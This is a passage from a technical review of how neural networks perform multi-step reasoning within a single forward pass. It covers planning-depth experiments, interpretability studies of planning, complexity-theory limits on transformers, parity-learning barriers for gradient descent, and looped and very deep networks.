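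After the transplant, the typical rank of the first problem's answer among the model's possible next tokens rose from 236th to 15th, over 409 pairs of problems. The model actually gave that answer in only 6% of cases, and in most of the other cases where its answer changed, the new answer was simply wrong. So the dots carry working that affects the result, but the model doesn't rely on them alone.

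In the addition task, the model tended to fail at the last step. When it got the sum wrong, both numbers were still readable at the dots, but the sum wasn't. Retrieving the facts was evidently easier for the model than combining them.

Greenblatt also measured how hard a mathematics problem models can solve without writing out their reasoning. He estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 solves half of the problems that would take a strong school-level competitor about three and a half minutes, and that the length of problem models can solve at this rate has doubled roughly every nine months. The human times are rough because the model estimated them itself. They also measure task length rather than serial depth, since a network can compute the partial products of a long multiplication in parallel.

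### How long a plan can training discover?

Answering a factual question can require a model both to find facts and to combine them. In path-finding puzzles, the model doesn't have to find the facts because the prompt contains everything it needs. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, gave models a list of links that form a star, with several branches of equal length leading out from a central node. The prompt also names the node at the end of one branch, and the model has to name the first node on the path from the center to that end.

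Suppose the branches from node 5 are 2–8–1, 4–9–3 and 7–6–0, and the target is node 3. Node 3 connects to 9 and 9 connects to 4, so the answer is 4. Nothing about node 4 itself distinguishes it from 2 or 7. Xu and colleagues count this as a planning depth of three, the number of links from the centre to the target, although tracing back from the target takes only two lookups.

Each model trained on puzzles of only one depth, and the training signal depended only on the final answer, so the model couldn't learn a short version of the method first.

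| Model | How it learned the task | Greatest depth solved better than chance | Lookups needed to trace back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer (1.6 million parameters) | Trained from scratch | 3 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Fine-tuned | 3 | 2 |
| Qwen 3 32B and GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 | 4 |
| Best fine-tuned models | Tested on deeper puzzles than in training | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning switched off | Examples in the prompt | 7 | 6 |

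"Better than chance" is a lenient standard. A model passed if it beat guessing by a statistically clear margin for at least one number of branches, so GPT-5.4's score of seven doesn't mean that it solved such puzzles reliably. Fine-tuning might have raised that score, but Xu and colleagues couldn't fine-tune GPT-5.4. The cost of training also limited how much data they could give GPT-4o.

Scale helped much more with wide puzzles than with deep ones. The small transformer couldn't solve puzzles with ten branches, while Qwen 2.5 7B solved them perfectly at depth three. But Qwen failed at depth four with any number of branches, and giving the small transformer more layers didn't help it solve deeper puzzles.

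The fourth row of the table matters most for the argument about gradient descent. Models trained on puzzles of depth six, seven or eight never did better than guessing, yet models trained on shallower puzzles could solve some puzzles at those depths. So the networks had enough layers for the longer search, and gradient descent could find the parameters for it by training on shallower puzzles. It couldn't find them by training on the deeper puzzles when the only signal was whether the final answer was right.

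The course of training suggests why. Models first learned to name any neighbour of the central node, which raised their accuracy to that of a guess among the neighbours. To improve further, they had to get the whole chain right, because getting only part of it right brought no benefit. At greater depths, the small transformer stayed at the guessing level and eventually memorised its training puzzles. The argument's third premise therefore holds in this case.

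The limit of five steps can be exceeded with different training. Xu and colleagues contrast their results with those of Saparov and colleagues (2025), who mixed shallow and deep puzzles and got small transformers to look at least 15 steps ahead in one pass. The limit therefore applies to learning a plan of a fixed depth from final answers alone. Most real training data contain problems of many depths, but they may not contain short versions of every long problem.

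The model's ability to carry out the plan was also limited. On puzzles deeper than those it was trained on, 95% of Qwen 2.5 7B's wrong answers were nodes on the correct branch, but not the first node. It had traced the path back from the target correctly but stopped before reaching the centre.

### Planning the end of a line

The studies so far mostly infer a network's procedure from its right and wrong answers. Others look for the procedure inside the network and then interfere with it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku by tracing features, patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts.

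When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". Changing the intermediate state therefore changed the answer as a second lookup would. Balesni and colleagues note that shortcut circuits operated alongside this two-step circuit, so a single answer can come partly from reasoning and partly from association.

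The same study found that Claude planned ahead when writing verse, choosing a line's last word first and then writing words that led to it. Claude was completing a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Features for "rabbit" were active before it had written any of the second line, and the line it wrote ended with that word. When the researchers suppressed those features, it wrote a different line that ended with "habit".

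*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses a similar standard. It counts a model as planning only if the model represents a later word internally and that representation causes it to write the word. One test was whether a model would choose "an" over "a" because it was about to write "accountant". Of five Qwen 3 models, only those with 14 billion parameters or more succeeded consistently.

A model can plan several words ahead without taking several steps in one pass. It can find a rhyme in one or two lookups, then run a new pass for each word leading up to it. Models also seem to plan only a short distance ahead in most text. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tested whether a model's internal state during written reasoning could be used to predict its next tokens. The correct token was among the top five guesses more than half the time for the next two tokens, and less often after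 that, except in tasks whose reasoning followed a regular pattern.

### Looking ahead in chess

Chess is a better test of depth, because a good move often makes sense only in light of the opponent's reply and the move after that. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a search program. Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network without the search program, choosing a move in a single pass. The network is a transformer that treats each square of the board much as a language model treats a token.

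The researchers chose puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one didn't. They then replaced the network's activations on one square at a time with activations from a slightly different position. Replacing them on the square that the player would move to two turns later was unusually damaging to the network's choice of first move, even though nothing had happened on that square yet. The researchers also found attention heads that carried information from the squares of later moves back to those of earlier ones. A probe, a small model that reads information from the activations, predicted the player's best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions with one clear best line.

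Together, the probe and the replacements are good evidence that the network uses information about a future move to choose the present one. The probe alone would show only that the information was present. But the evidence covers three moves (the player's own, the reply and the player's next) in positions where one line of play stands out. Leela's network also learned by imitating the results of a search program, which gave it a far more informative target than the result of the game.

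### Planning in Sokoban

The most developed example is a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares in a warehouse. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level impossible, and a good player has to plan. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez and colleagues (2019) trained networks on Sokoban by reinforcement learning, with no search program and no instruction to plan. Their main design had three recurrent layers and ran all three layers three times before every move.

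The trained network solved more levels if the experimenters made it stand still for a few moves at the start. Standing still changed nothing on the board and only gave the network more updates, so the improvement must have come from extra internal computation. Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Planning in a Recurrent Neural Network that Plays Sokoban* (2024) and found that the network had learned to give itself extra time by sometimes pacing in circles before pushing a box in difficult positions.

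In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues (2025) trained probes to read the plan from the network's state. For each square, the probes read the direction in which the agent planned to step onto it or push a box off it. The decoded plans often covered many future moves, and they became more accurate with each update while the agent stood still. When the researchers wrote a different plan into the network's state, the agent tended to follow it. The network appeared to extend its plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and to revise the parts that failed. These plans emerged during training at about the same time as the agent began to benefit from standing still.

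Here gradient descent produced a search procedure whose steps build on one another, contrary to the argument for shallow thinking. The training gradients ran back over only 20 moves at a time, or 60 runs through the layers. Counting the repeated updates, that is a long horizon compared with those of the language models in Khandelwal and colleagues' experiments, but the learned procedure wasn't limited to that horizon. Every update uses the same parameters, so the network can run more rounds of planning than it usually had in training.

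The procedure is still narrow. Every Sokoban level requires the same kind of search, and the network trained on an enormous number of them, including many easy ones that it could solve before it planned well. Taufeeque and colleagues modified the network to work on boards larger than the 10-by-10 ones it had trained on, and it solved some hard levels there. In language models, researchers have used interventions to trace chains of only a few steps, and nobody knows whether training on varied text could produce a search procedure that works across subjects.

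## When can gradient descent find a multi-step solution?

The path-finding experiments showed that gradient descent can fail to learn a long search from final answers alone, even when the network has enough layers to perform it. Theorists have proved results both about what a network can represent and about what training can find.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

The limit on tracking five objects that Merrill and colleagues described builds on *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022). That paper proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers, answering in one pass, can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class that circuits of fixed depth can handle. A longer text lets the model do more work in parallel, but not more steps in sequence.

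The proof assumes that the precision of the numbers inside the transformer grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (2024) proves the same limit for precision far higher than is practical.

Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limit to the parallelism that makes transformers quick to train at large scale, and speculate that any equally parallel design would have a similar limit. They also say the limit might help learning by narrowing the range of functions to search, though they have no evidence for this.

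The theorem concerns inputs of unlimited length, so a transformer may still solve short cases of a problem that it can't solve in general. The theorem also doesn't cover a model that reads its own earlier output.

Showing that a particular problem is out of reach also requires a proof that no fixed-depth circuit of this kind can solve it. Nobody has proved this for the problems below, so the claims that they are out of reach depend on unproved conjectures.

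| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Everything a fixed-depth transformer can do in one pass is in TC⁰ | Proved, given limited precision |
| It can't track five objects through swap sequences of every length | True if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
| It can't always tell whether a network of one-way roads has a route between two places | True if TC⁰ ≠ NL |
| It can't always tell whether a list of if-then rules leads to a contradiction | True if TC⁰ ≠ P |
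| A transformer whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length can track the objects and find the route | Proved |
| Such a transformer can't always check the if-then rules | True if NC ≠ P |

P contains the problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some power of the input length. NC contains those that a large parallel computer can solve much faster, and NL contains problems that need very little memory. Each class in the list TC⁰, NC¹, NL, P includes the one before it, so if TC⁰ differs from NC¹, it also differs from NL and P. The claim about tracking objects therefore needs the strongest of the first three assumptions.

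### How far a little more depth goes

The positive results in the table come from *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025). These results rely on the same shortcut as the pointer task, so doubling the problem's length adds only one round.

One version of their construction tracks a system with a fixed number of states over $n$ items with $4\lceil\log_2 n\rceil+5$ layers. A 32-layer transformer can therefore handle 64 items, and an 80-layer one 262,144. (The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000, apparently because it doesn't round the logarithm up to a whole number.)

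Finding a route among $n$ places takes $2\lceil\log_2 n\rceil+18$ layers, so 32 layers are enough for 128 places. But the construction also needs $n^3$ blank tokens as working space, which is more than two million for 128 places. In practice, input length would be a problem long before network depth.

These constructions show that suitable parameters exist. To see whether training finds them, Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers to keep track of rearrangements of five objects. They used 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 rearrangements, and measured how far into a sequence the best network of each size stayed at least 95% accurate. The results closely fitted the line

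$$\text{layers} \approx 4.8\log_2 n - 15.8$$

By this formula, 12 layers can track about 55 rearrangements and 24 layers about 310. Doubling the number of rearrangements takes about five more layers, close to the four that the construction needs. Extra width helped far less, since doubling the width of a six-layer network added about seven rearrangements.

Gradient descent used the extra layers well here, but the training data made the problem easier to learn. Each network received the correct running result after every rearrangement, so every long sequence also contained all the shorter versions of the problem.

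### Parity and the uninformative gradient

The parity problem, a much simpler task, shows what can happen without such help. A network sees random 30-bit inputs and has to learn whether the number of ones in a secret subset of the bit positions is odd or even. There are $2^{30}$ possible subsets, or about a billion.

In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah trained networks with one hidden layer on parity problems. The networks were wide enough to represent every possible parity, but learning became harder as the number of bits grew. At around 30 bits, the networks did no better than guessing after a reasonable amount of training.

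The explanation comes from comparing the gradients that different secret subsets would produce at the same parameter values $w$. Write $\nabla F_h(w)$ for the gradient when the target is $h$, and $\bar g(w)$ for the average gradient over all $2^d$ targets on $d$ bits. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that

$$\mathbb{E}_h\,\lVert\nabla F_h(w)-\bar g(w)\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{G(w)^2}{2^d}$$

where $G(w)$ measures how strongly the network's output responds to its parameters. With 30 bits, the part of the gradient that depends on the target has an average squared size of at most $2^{-30}$, relative to $G^2$. Its typical size is therefore at most $2^{-15}$, or about 0.00003, relative to $G$. The rest of the gradient is the same whichever subset is the right one.

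Training estimates the gradient from examples, and the random error in an average of $N$ examples is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt N$. Detecting a signal of $2^{-15}$ would therefore take about $2^{30}$ examples, as many as there are possible inputs. Yet about 40 examples are almost always enough to identify the subset. Each one gives a linear equation modulo 2, and Gaussian elimination solves the resulting system.

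The bound holds for any differentiable network, so a deeper or wider one wouldn't help. But it applies to the parity of a randomly chosen subset of bits. If engineers know the subset in advance, they can design a network for it, and a suitable LSTM can learn the parity of all the bits. This fits Bengio and colleagues' success in training a network to tell odd counts from even ones by starting with short sequences.

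The bound also doesn't prove that every form of gradient descent fails. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) points out that the right algorithm can reconstruct a parity from the gradients on a list of individual random inputs. When updated on one example at a time, a specially constructed network can in effect run any efficient learning algorithm. Different parts of that network are designed to carry out different steps of the algorithm, so the result is little evidence about networks with ordinary random starting weights.

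### Why this isn't a vanishing gradient

The parity networks had only one hidden layer, so their gradients didn't pass through the long product of shrinking Jacobians that makes gradients vanish. Their gradients could be large and still carry almost no information about the target. Residual connections and gates preserve the size of the signal, so they don't address this problem.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues studied vanishing gradients separately, using a function that rounds its input down to one of 56 levels. The function's slope is zero almost everywhere, so ordinary gradient descent gets no signal. A different update rule solved the problem efficiently.

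Parity is hard for gradient descent because a partial solution earns nothing. Suppose each bit is +1 or −1 and the target is the product $x_1x_2x_3$. A network has already worked out $x_1x_2$ and uses it in its answer with some weight $a$. Its average squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x_1x_2x_3-a\,x_1x_2)^2\big]=1+a^2$$

The third bit is equally likely to keep or reverse the partial product's sign, so the partial product alone doesn't help predict the answer. The error is lowest at $a=0$, and training therefore moves the network away from using its correct intermediate result in this way. The earlier example of five weak links was less severe because its gradient, though small, still pointed towards the solution. Here the network also has to find which bits belong in the product, and there are about 30 million ways to choose ten bits from 30.

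A second experiment in the same paper shows how early this trouble can begin. Each example was a set of small images, each containing a line that sloped up or down, and the network had to compute the parity of the slopes. One part of the network classified each image, and another combined the results.

When trained only on the final answer, the network learned with one or two images but failed completely with three. When it was also given the correct slope for each image, it reached a good solution in 2,500 updates, whereas 20,000 had not been enough without the slopes. The network could therefore learn both parts of the task, but not together from the final answer alone. With three images, the useful part of the gradient at the start of training was so small compared with the noise that rounding errors could have hidden it.

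### Deep functions with no shallow approximation

Gradient descent can similarly fail to learn a function even when a deep network could compute it exactly. *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2021) uses an example based on work by Telgarsky. Given a number between 0 and 1, the network has to determine whether its $n$th binary digit is 0.

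For $n=20$, the correct answer alternates across about a million narrow strips. A deep network can produce this pattern by folding the range in half at each layer, which doubles the number of strips. A shallow network would need an enormous number of units. A trivial guess has a loss of 1, and by Malach and colleagues' formula, no network with ten layers of 100 units can get the loss below about 0.9999 when $n=100$.

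They call a function weakly approximable if some simpler network can beat the trivial guess by a margin that shrinks no faster than a power of $1/n$. They prove that if even very wide three-layer networks can't weakly approximate a function, gradient descent barely reduces a deep network's loss on it in any number of steps that grows only as a power of $n$.

The proof considers the network near its starting weights, where the effect of each parameter on the output is a smooth function of the input. A wide three-layer network can approximate any such function. If the target has almost no correlation with anything three-layer networks can compute, it therefore has almost none with the effect of any single parameter, and no parameter receives a useful correction. As with parity, an intermediate result doesn't help, because a network that computes the nineteenth digit perfectly can still predict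 the twentieth no better than chance.

The theorem has a narrow setting:

- It covers exact gradient descent, which averages over all possible inputs, not training on sampled examples.
- The inputs are spread evenly over a space with a fixed number of dimensions.
- The activation functions must be differentiable, which excludes the common ReLU (a unit that outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones on unchanged).
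- The function is hard to learn because it changes extremely steeply, which many multi-step problems may not do.

A second theorem in the paper covers statistical query algorithms, a broader group of methods that learn only from approximate averages over the data. Such a method can begin to learn a class of functions if and only if linear combinations of a manageable set of fixed features can weakly approximate them. Random parities don't meet this condition either.

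Neither theorem rules out gradient descent learning deep functions. Training needs a shallow approximation to start from, but that approximation can be weak, and the finished function can be much deeper. A function meets this condition if a shallow network can get 51% of the cases right, even if only a deep one can get nearly all of them right. *Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks* (2019) gives an example in which training one layer at a time learned functions that shallow networks can't express efficiently.

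A recent result suggests that the binary-digit example isn't a good model of multi-step reasoning. Each fold doubles the slope of the function, so 20 layers multiply it by about a million. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (Nakhleh and Nowak, 2026) shows that if limits on the weights prevent this compounding, ReLU networks can't oscillate rapidly in any direction, however many layers they have. When the input is a single number, extra layers then add almost nothing to what the network can represent. Much of the apparent benefit of depth in this example therefore comes from multiplying slopes rather than from taking more steps. The analysis is limited to fully connected networks and doesn't cover training.

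### Rewarding each partial result

Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, made a parity learnable by adding its partial products to the target. For ten of 30 bits, the new target was

$$S_{10}=x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3+\cdots+x_1x_2\cdots x_{10}$$

They trained the same five-layer residual network, with the same settings, on this sum and on the final product alone. The network learned the sum to a very small error but made no progress on the product. It learned the sum's terms in order from shortest to longest.

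Each term accounts for a tenth of the target's variance, so learning $x_1$ removes a tenth of the error before the network learns anything else. Once it has learned $x_1x_2$, it needs to find only one more bit to get the next term. A search that adds one bit at a time checks at most 255 candidates in total, compared with the 30 million possible products of ten bits.

Abbe and colleagues say that a function has the staircase property if every term with two or more bits can be turned into another of the function's terms by removing one bit. They proved that a form of gradient descent can learn such functions in time polynomial in the number of bits, the number of terms and the range of the terms' sizes. Their proof uses randomly connected networks of squaring units and trains one neuron at a time, layer by layer. The experiment with ordinary training suggests that the effect is more general.

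The lower steps seem essential. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that ordinary networks can't learn certain staircases that begin with long products, even though another kind of algorithm can.

Although these networks learned in many stages, the function they learned doesn't need many dependent steps, because a network with one hidden layer can represent any parity. The staircase therefore explains how gradient descent can learn a complicated function, but it isn't an example of learning one that needs many dependent steps.

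Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) studied functions that benefit from depth. They described backward feature correction, in which training the later layers also corrects errors in features that the earlier layers learned only roughly. According to Abbe and colleagues' summary, deep networks trained end to end provably learn these functions, while shallower networks and methods with fixed features do not.

The target is a sum of neurons from a well-behaved network of squaring units, so simple neurons can contribute directly to the answer and training can learn them first. The network can have at most $\log\log n$ layers for $n$ inputs, which is only four layers for 65,536 inputs if the logarithms are base two.

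### Learning long chains from short ones

*Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani et al., 2025) provides the closest theoretical match to the pointer task. Its task alternates between rules the network must store in its weights and rules given in the prompt. For example, a prompt might contain the facts that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, followed by the question of what day John plays. To answer, the network must supply the fact that a quarterback plays football.

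In the formal version, every rule is a permutation, which rearranges $N$ items. The network starts with an item $x$ and computes

$$f(x)=\sigma_k(\pi_k(\cdots\sigma_1(\pi_1(x))\cdots))$$

The prompt gives the permutations $\sigma_1,\ldots,\sigma_k$, and the network has to learn $\pi_1,\ldots,\pi_k$. A transformer can do this with $\log_2 k+1$ layers by combining neighbouring steps, so five layers are enough for $k=16$. Theorists believe that a transformer of reasonable size needs a depth of about $\log k$ for closely related tasks, so these problems probably require more serial depth than parity does.

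If the training data contain only the final answers to problems of length $k$, any statistical query algorithm needs an amount of data or computation that grows exponentially with $k$. Gradient descent broadly behaves like such an algorithm, so this is strong evidence that it would fail too. A learner with unlimited computing power would need only a number of examples roughly proportional to $Nk$, so the data do contain enough information.

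Adding shorter problems to the training data removes the exponential dependence on $k$. Wang and colleagues trained a transformer first on problems of length 1, then 2, then 4 and so on. The first layer learned the hidden permutations from the shortest problems. Each later layer learned to join two results from the layer below, doubling the length it could handle. They proved that a number of examples roughly proportional to $k^4N^6$ is enough, which is still large but polynomial in $k$.

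The same number of examples is enough if all the lengths are mixed from the start. While one layer is untrained, its attention spreads evenly over all positions, so the layer above receives only an average with no useful information. The upper layer's gradient is then zero, even though the error signal doesn't have far to travel. Once the lower layer works, the upper layer receives a useful signal. The network therefore learns its layers from the bottom up, even though the examples are in no particular order.

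Wang and colleagues prove their theorems for a much easier task than normal training. Their transformer has only attention layers, and they fix some of its weights in advance to match the known solution. In experiments with this simplified design, a five-layer network learned 16-fold composition from ordered data and a four-layer one learned 8-fold composition from mixed data.

They also trained a more standard transformer, with feed-forward layers and the Adam optimiser, on 4-fold composition. It learned from a mixture of 1-fold, 2-fold and 4-fold problems but failed when trained on 4-fold problems alone. The experiment is small, but it agrees with the path-finding results.

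### Supplying the intermediate steps

A teacher can supply the intermediate results of a long problem instead of shorter problems. To teach the parity of eight secret bits out of 30, a teacher could give the parities of four pairs, then of two groups of four, and finally of all eight. Each step combines two values, so the learner has only 435 possible pairs to consider for each of the first steps, compared with almost six million possible sets of eight.

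Wies and colleagues (2022) showed that supervising intermediate steps can make otherwise unlearnable problems of this kind learnable. Kim and Suzuki (2024) proved a related result for transformers. According to Wang and colleagues, the result is that a single-layer transformer that learns to predict the intermediate parities can learn the parity of $k$ out of $d$ bits from a number of examples that grows only polynomially in $d$ and $k$.

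The teacher has to know the secret subset to write down these steps, so the training data already reveal much of the solution. These results show that gradient descent can learn a chain of steps that someone demonstrates, but not that it can discover one from the final answer alone.

In all these positive results, each new step lowers the loss once the earlier steps have been learned. Abbe and colleagues achieved this through their choice of target function, Wang and colleagues through their choice of problems, and Kim and Suzuki by labelling intermediate results. According to the third premise of the argument for shallow thinking, learning one more step doesn't lower the loss, because each step is useless without the rest. That is true of a random parity but much less true of arithmetic, where textbooks contain short sums as well as long ones and often show the working.

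The condition also matters less when a chain is short. The network in the line-drawing experiment was trained only on final answers, but it learned to combine two images because the search was small enough. And a step can help in ways other than improving predictions. In the grokking experiment, the two-step procedure probably replaced memorised answers because it stored the same information more compactly.

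### Can one algorithm gradually become another?

Even when a deep solution would have a lower loss than a shallow one, gradient descent has to move from the shallow solution to the deep one in small steps. One participant in a forum discussion thought this would rarely be a problem, because a large network has so many parameters that some direction should almost always weaken the shallow solution and strengthen the deeper one without making the network's predictions worse.

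Another participant, drawing on experience designing computer chips, objected that algorithms often have no such path between them. A simple multiplication circuit adds up partial products. Karatsuba's method splits each number in two and needs fewer of the smaller multiplications. The participant couldn't see how to change the first circuit into the second without passing through versions that work worse than either. Changing any single connection in a memory chip also does harm, although changing many at once might produce a better design.

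The first participant replied that a large enough network could contain both algorithms and combine their answers:

$$a\cdot\text{simple}(x,y)+(1-a)\cdot\text{Karatsuba}(x,y)$$

Training could then gradually lower $a$ from 1 to 0. But the other participant pointed out that this removes the old algorithm only after the new one has formed. The first participant conceded that two complete multiplication algorithms were unlikely to develop side by side by chance.

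Whether the second algorithm can form depends on whether its parts are useful before it is complete. Karatsuba's method is built from smaller multiplications, so training on many short problems would reinforce some of its parts, but the step that combines them would still have to reduce the loss. The network in the grokking experiment did make this kind of change, but its training data also contained the individual facts, so it could learn each lookup separately before it learned to chain them.

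## Do deeper or looped networks learn deeper computation?

The networks that tracked rearrangements of five objects could follow longer sequences when they had more layers. But the deepest had only 24 layers, and during training the networks were given the correct result after every rearrangement. Other researchers have built much deeper networks, some by stacking up to 1,024 layers and others by running the same few layers repeatedly. Repeating layers lets them change a network's depth even after training.

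### A thousand layers

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, usually with networks of two to five layers. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, controlled simulated robots with residual networks of 4 to 1,024 layers. The agents had to learn to reach goals without demonstrations or rewards. The method, contrastive reinforcement learning, trains two components:

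1. The critic learns to judge which goals an action leads towards. It compares each action with states that the agent later reached in the same run and with states from other runs, and learns to tell them apart.
2. The actor learns to choose the action that the critic rates as most likely to lead to the goal.

Increasing the depth from 4 layers to as many as 64 improved performance by 2 to 5 times in robotic manipulation, over 20 times in long mazes and over 50 times on tasks with a humanoid body. Performance was measured as the number of time steps, out of 1,000, that the agent spent near its goal. A fifty-fold improvement is possible only if the 4-layer network scored 20 or less, so the largest ratios partly reflect very low scores at 4 layers.

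Performance often jumped at a critical depth, such as 8 layers in one maze and 64 in a U-shaped maze for the humanoid. The humanoid fell over or threw itself towards the goal with 4 layers, but walked upright with 16. A 256-layer network learned to vault over the wall of the U-shaped maze, and performance in that maze kept improving up to 1,024 layers. The actor's loss exploded early in training at 1,024 layers, so the researchers limited the actor to 512 and used 1,024 only for the critic.

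Depth also helped more than width. Networks with 8 layers of 256 units outperformed networks with 4 layers of 2,048 units in all three environments used for the comparison. The wider networks had about 32 times as many weights between hidden layers, so the deeper networks didn't do better because they had more parameters.

Some of the benefit came from better exploration, but deeper networks also learned more from the same data. Wang and colleagues had one network collect experience while a deep and a shallow network both learned from it. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when it was shallow.

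Depth also changed the critic's estimates. In a maze where the agent first had to move away from the goal, a 4-layer critic's estimates seemed to depend on straight-line distance, even through a wall, while a 64-layer critic's estimates followed the shape of the maze. In another test, the networks were trained only on goals up to 3 units from the start. The 64-layer networks sometimes reached a goal at the far end of a 6-unit maze, but the 4-layer networks reached only the easiest test goal, 4 units away.

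These results are strong evidence that gradient descent can make use of many layers, but they don't show that the networks reason in long chains. An agent sees its new position after every action, so it can complete a long route through many separate decisions, each based on a good estimate of distance. Representing those distances accurately may take many layers without taking many dependent steps. The researchers didn't trace intermediate results from layer to layer. The jumps in performance don't show that the networks learned longer chains of reasoning either, because a small improvement in balance can decide whether a humanoid walks or falls.

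The benefit of depth also depended on the training method. Temporal-difference methods, which learn partly from their own later predictions, gained nothing from more than 4 layers and sometimes got worse. Contrastive learning gained little from depth when the agent learned only from a fixed set of recordings.

### How a looped network works

A looped network gets its depth by reusing layers:

1. A few initial layers turn the input into a representation $e$.
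2. A shared block of layers reads $e$ and the current state $s_{t-1}$, and produces a new state $s_t$. The network repeats this step $T$ times with the same parameters.
3. A few final layers turn $s_T$ into the answer.

A network with two initial layers, four looped layers and two final layers has the parameters of eight layers. With 32 loops, the input passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers.

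The gradient for the shared parameters $\theta$ is a sum with one term for each loop, just as a recurrent network that reads a sequence has one term for each step. Full backpropagation keeps every term but requires storing the activations from every loop. Truncated backpropagation keeps only the terms for the last $B$ loops. The earlier loops still affect the answer, but training can change what they compute only through updates calculated from the last $B$ loops, which share the same parameters.

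A deep equilibrium model avoids choosing a number of loops. *Deep Equilibrium Models* (2019) describes a network whose output is a fixed point, a state $z^*$ that the shared block leaves unchanged, so that $z^*=f(z^*,x)$. A root-finding program looks for this state directly. If $J$ is the Jacobian of $f$ at the fixed point, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z^*}\,(I-J)^{-1}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta}$$

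*TorchDEQ* (2023) explains that the memory this takes doesn't depend on how many steps the solver needed. The result is still a numerical approximation, and *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models* (2025) notes that a good approximation can take many solver steps.

The implicit gradient is closely related to the truncated one. If repeated multiplication by $J$ shrinks the signal to zero, then

$$(I-J)^{-1}=I+J+J^2+J^3+\cdots$$

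and each successive term reaches one loop further back. Suppose every loop multiplies the signal by 0.8. The whole series adds up to 5 and its first four terms to 2.95, so backpropagating through only four loops loses 41% of the gradient.

Equilibrium models can have limited serial depth, even though people sometimes call them infinitely deep. If a block multiplies every difference between states by 0.8 on each loop, only about a thousandth of any difference remains after 30 loops, and running a thousand more changes almost nothing.

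### Small problems in training, large ones afterwards

In *Universal Transformers*, Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018) built a transformer that reuses its layers. It outperformed standard transformers on a range of algorithmic and language tasks, including LAMBADA, the test of predicting the last word of a passage. It could also learn when to stop looping, using a method called adaptive computation time.

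Learning when to stop looping has been less successful than looping itself. *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) cites the criticism that the gradient for the penalty on computation is biased because it passes back only through the last step. In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026), a Universal Transformer with adaptive stopping used barely more loops on harder problems. Its accuracy at deciding whether two points in a graph were connected fell to chance once the route between them had eight links.

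A different approach is to choose the number of loops by hand and increase it for harder problems. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021), Schwarzschild and colleagues trained recurrent networks on easy mazes, chess puzzles and prefix sums (the running totals of a sequence). The networks solved harder cases when they looped more times. The researchers acknowledged that difficulty is much harder to define for chess than for the other two tasks.

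*End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (Bansal, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2022) greatly extended the range. A network trained on 9×9 mazes reliably solved 59×59 and 201×201 mazes when it ran for more iterations. Earlier networks got worse when they ran for too many iterations, a problem known as overthinking. One of the remedies was to give the network the maze again at every step, so that it always had access to the original problem. Later looped models feed $e$ into every loop for the same reason.

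*Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a smaller experiment in which a single attention block learned to identify which points in a graph are connected. It was trained with three loops on paths of four points, with no separate targets for its intermediate states. With six loops at test time, it classified every pair correctly on paths of 16 points. With fewer loops, it missed some connections, and with more, it produced false ones.

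The ends of a 16-point path are 15 links apart, so the network can't have moved along the path one link per loop. It must have joined longer stretches, as in the shortcut for the pointer task. This took fewer dependent rounds than there were links, but still used twice as many loops as any training signal had crossed.

### Tiny recursive networks

In 2025, two very small looped networks attracted attention by solving puzzles that were hard for language models. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) presents a network with 27 million parameters that learned Sudoku, mazes and ARC tasks from about 1,000 examples each. An ARC task requires working out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applying it to a new grid. The network has one module that updates often and another that updates occasionally. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) gives the 27-million-parameter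 network's score on the ARC-AGI-1 set as 40.3%.

The model's training horizon is short. According to *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2026), the gradient passes only through the last update of each module, and training treats all earlier states as constants.

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, simplified the design to one two-layer network with 7 million parameters, the Tiny Recursive Model. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. In the usual setting, the network runs 21 times before each weight update, and backpropagation covers only the last seven runs. The network then continues from the state it has reached, so the full computation is much longer than the part covered by any one backward pass.

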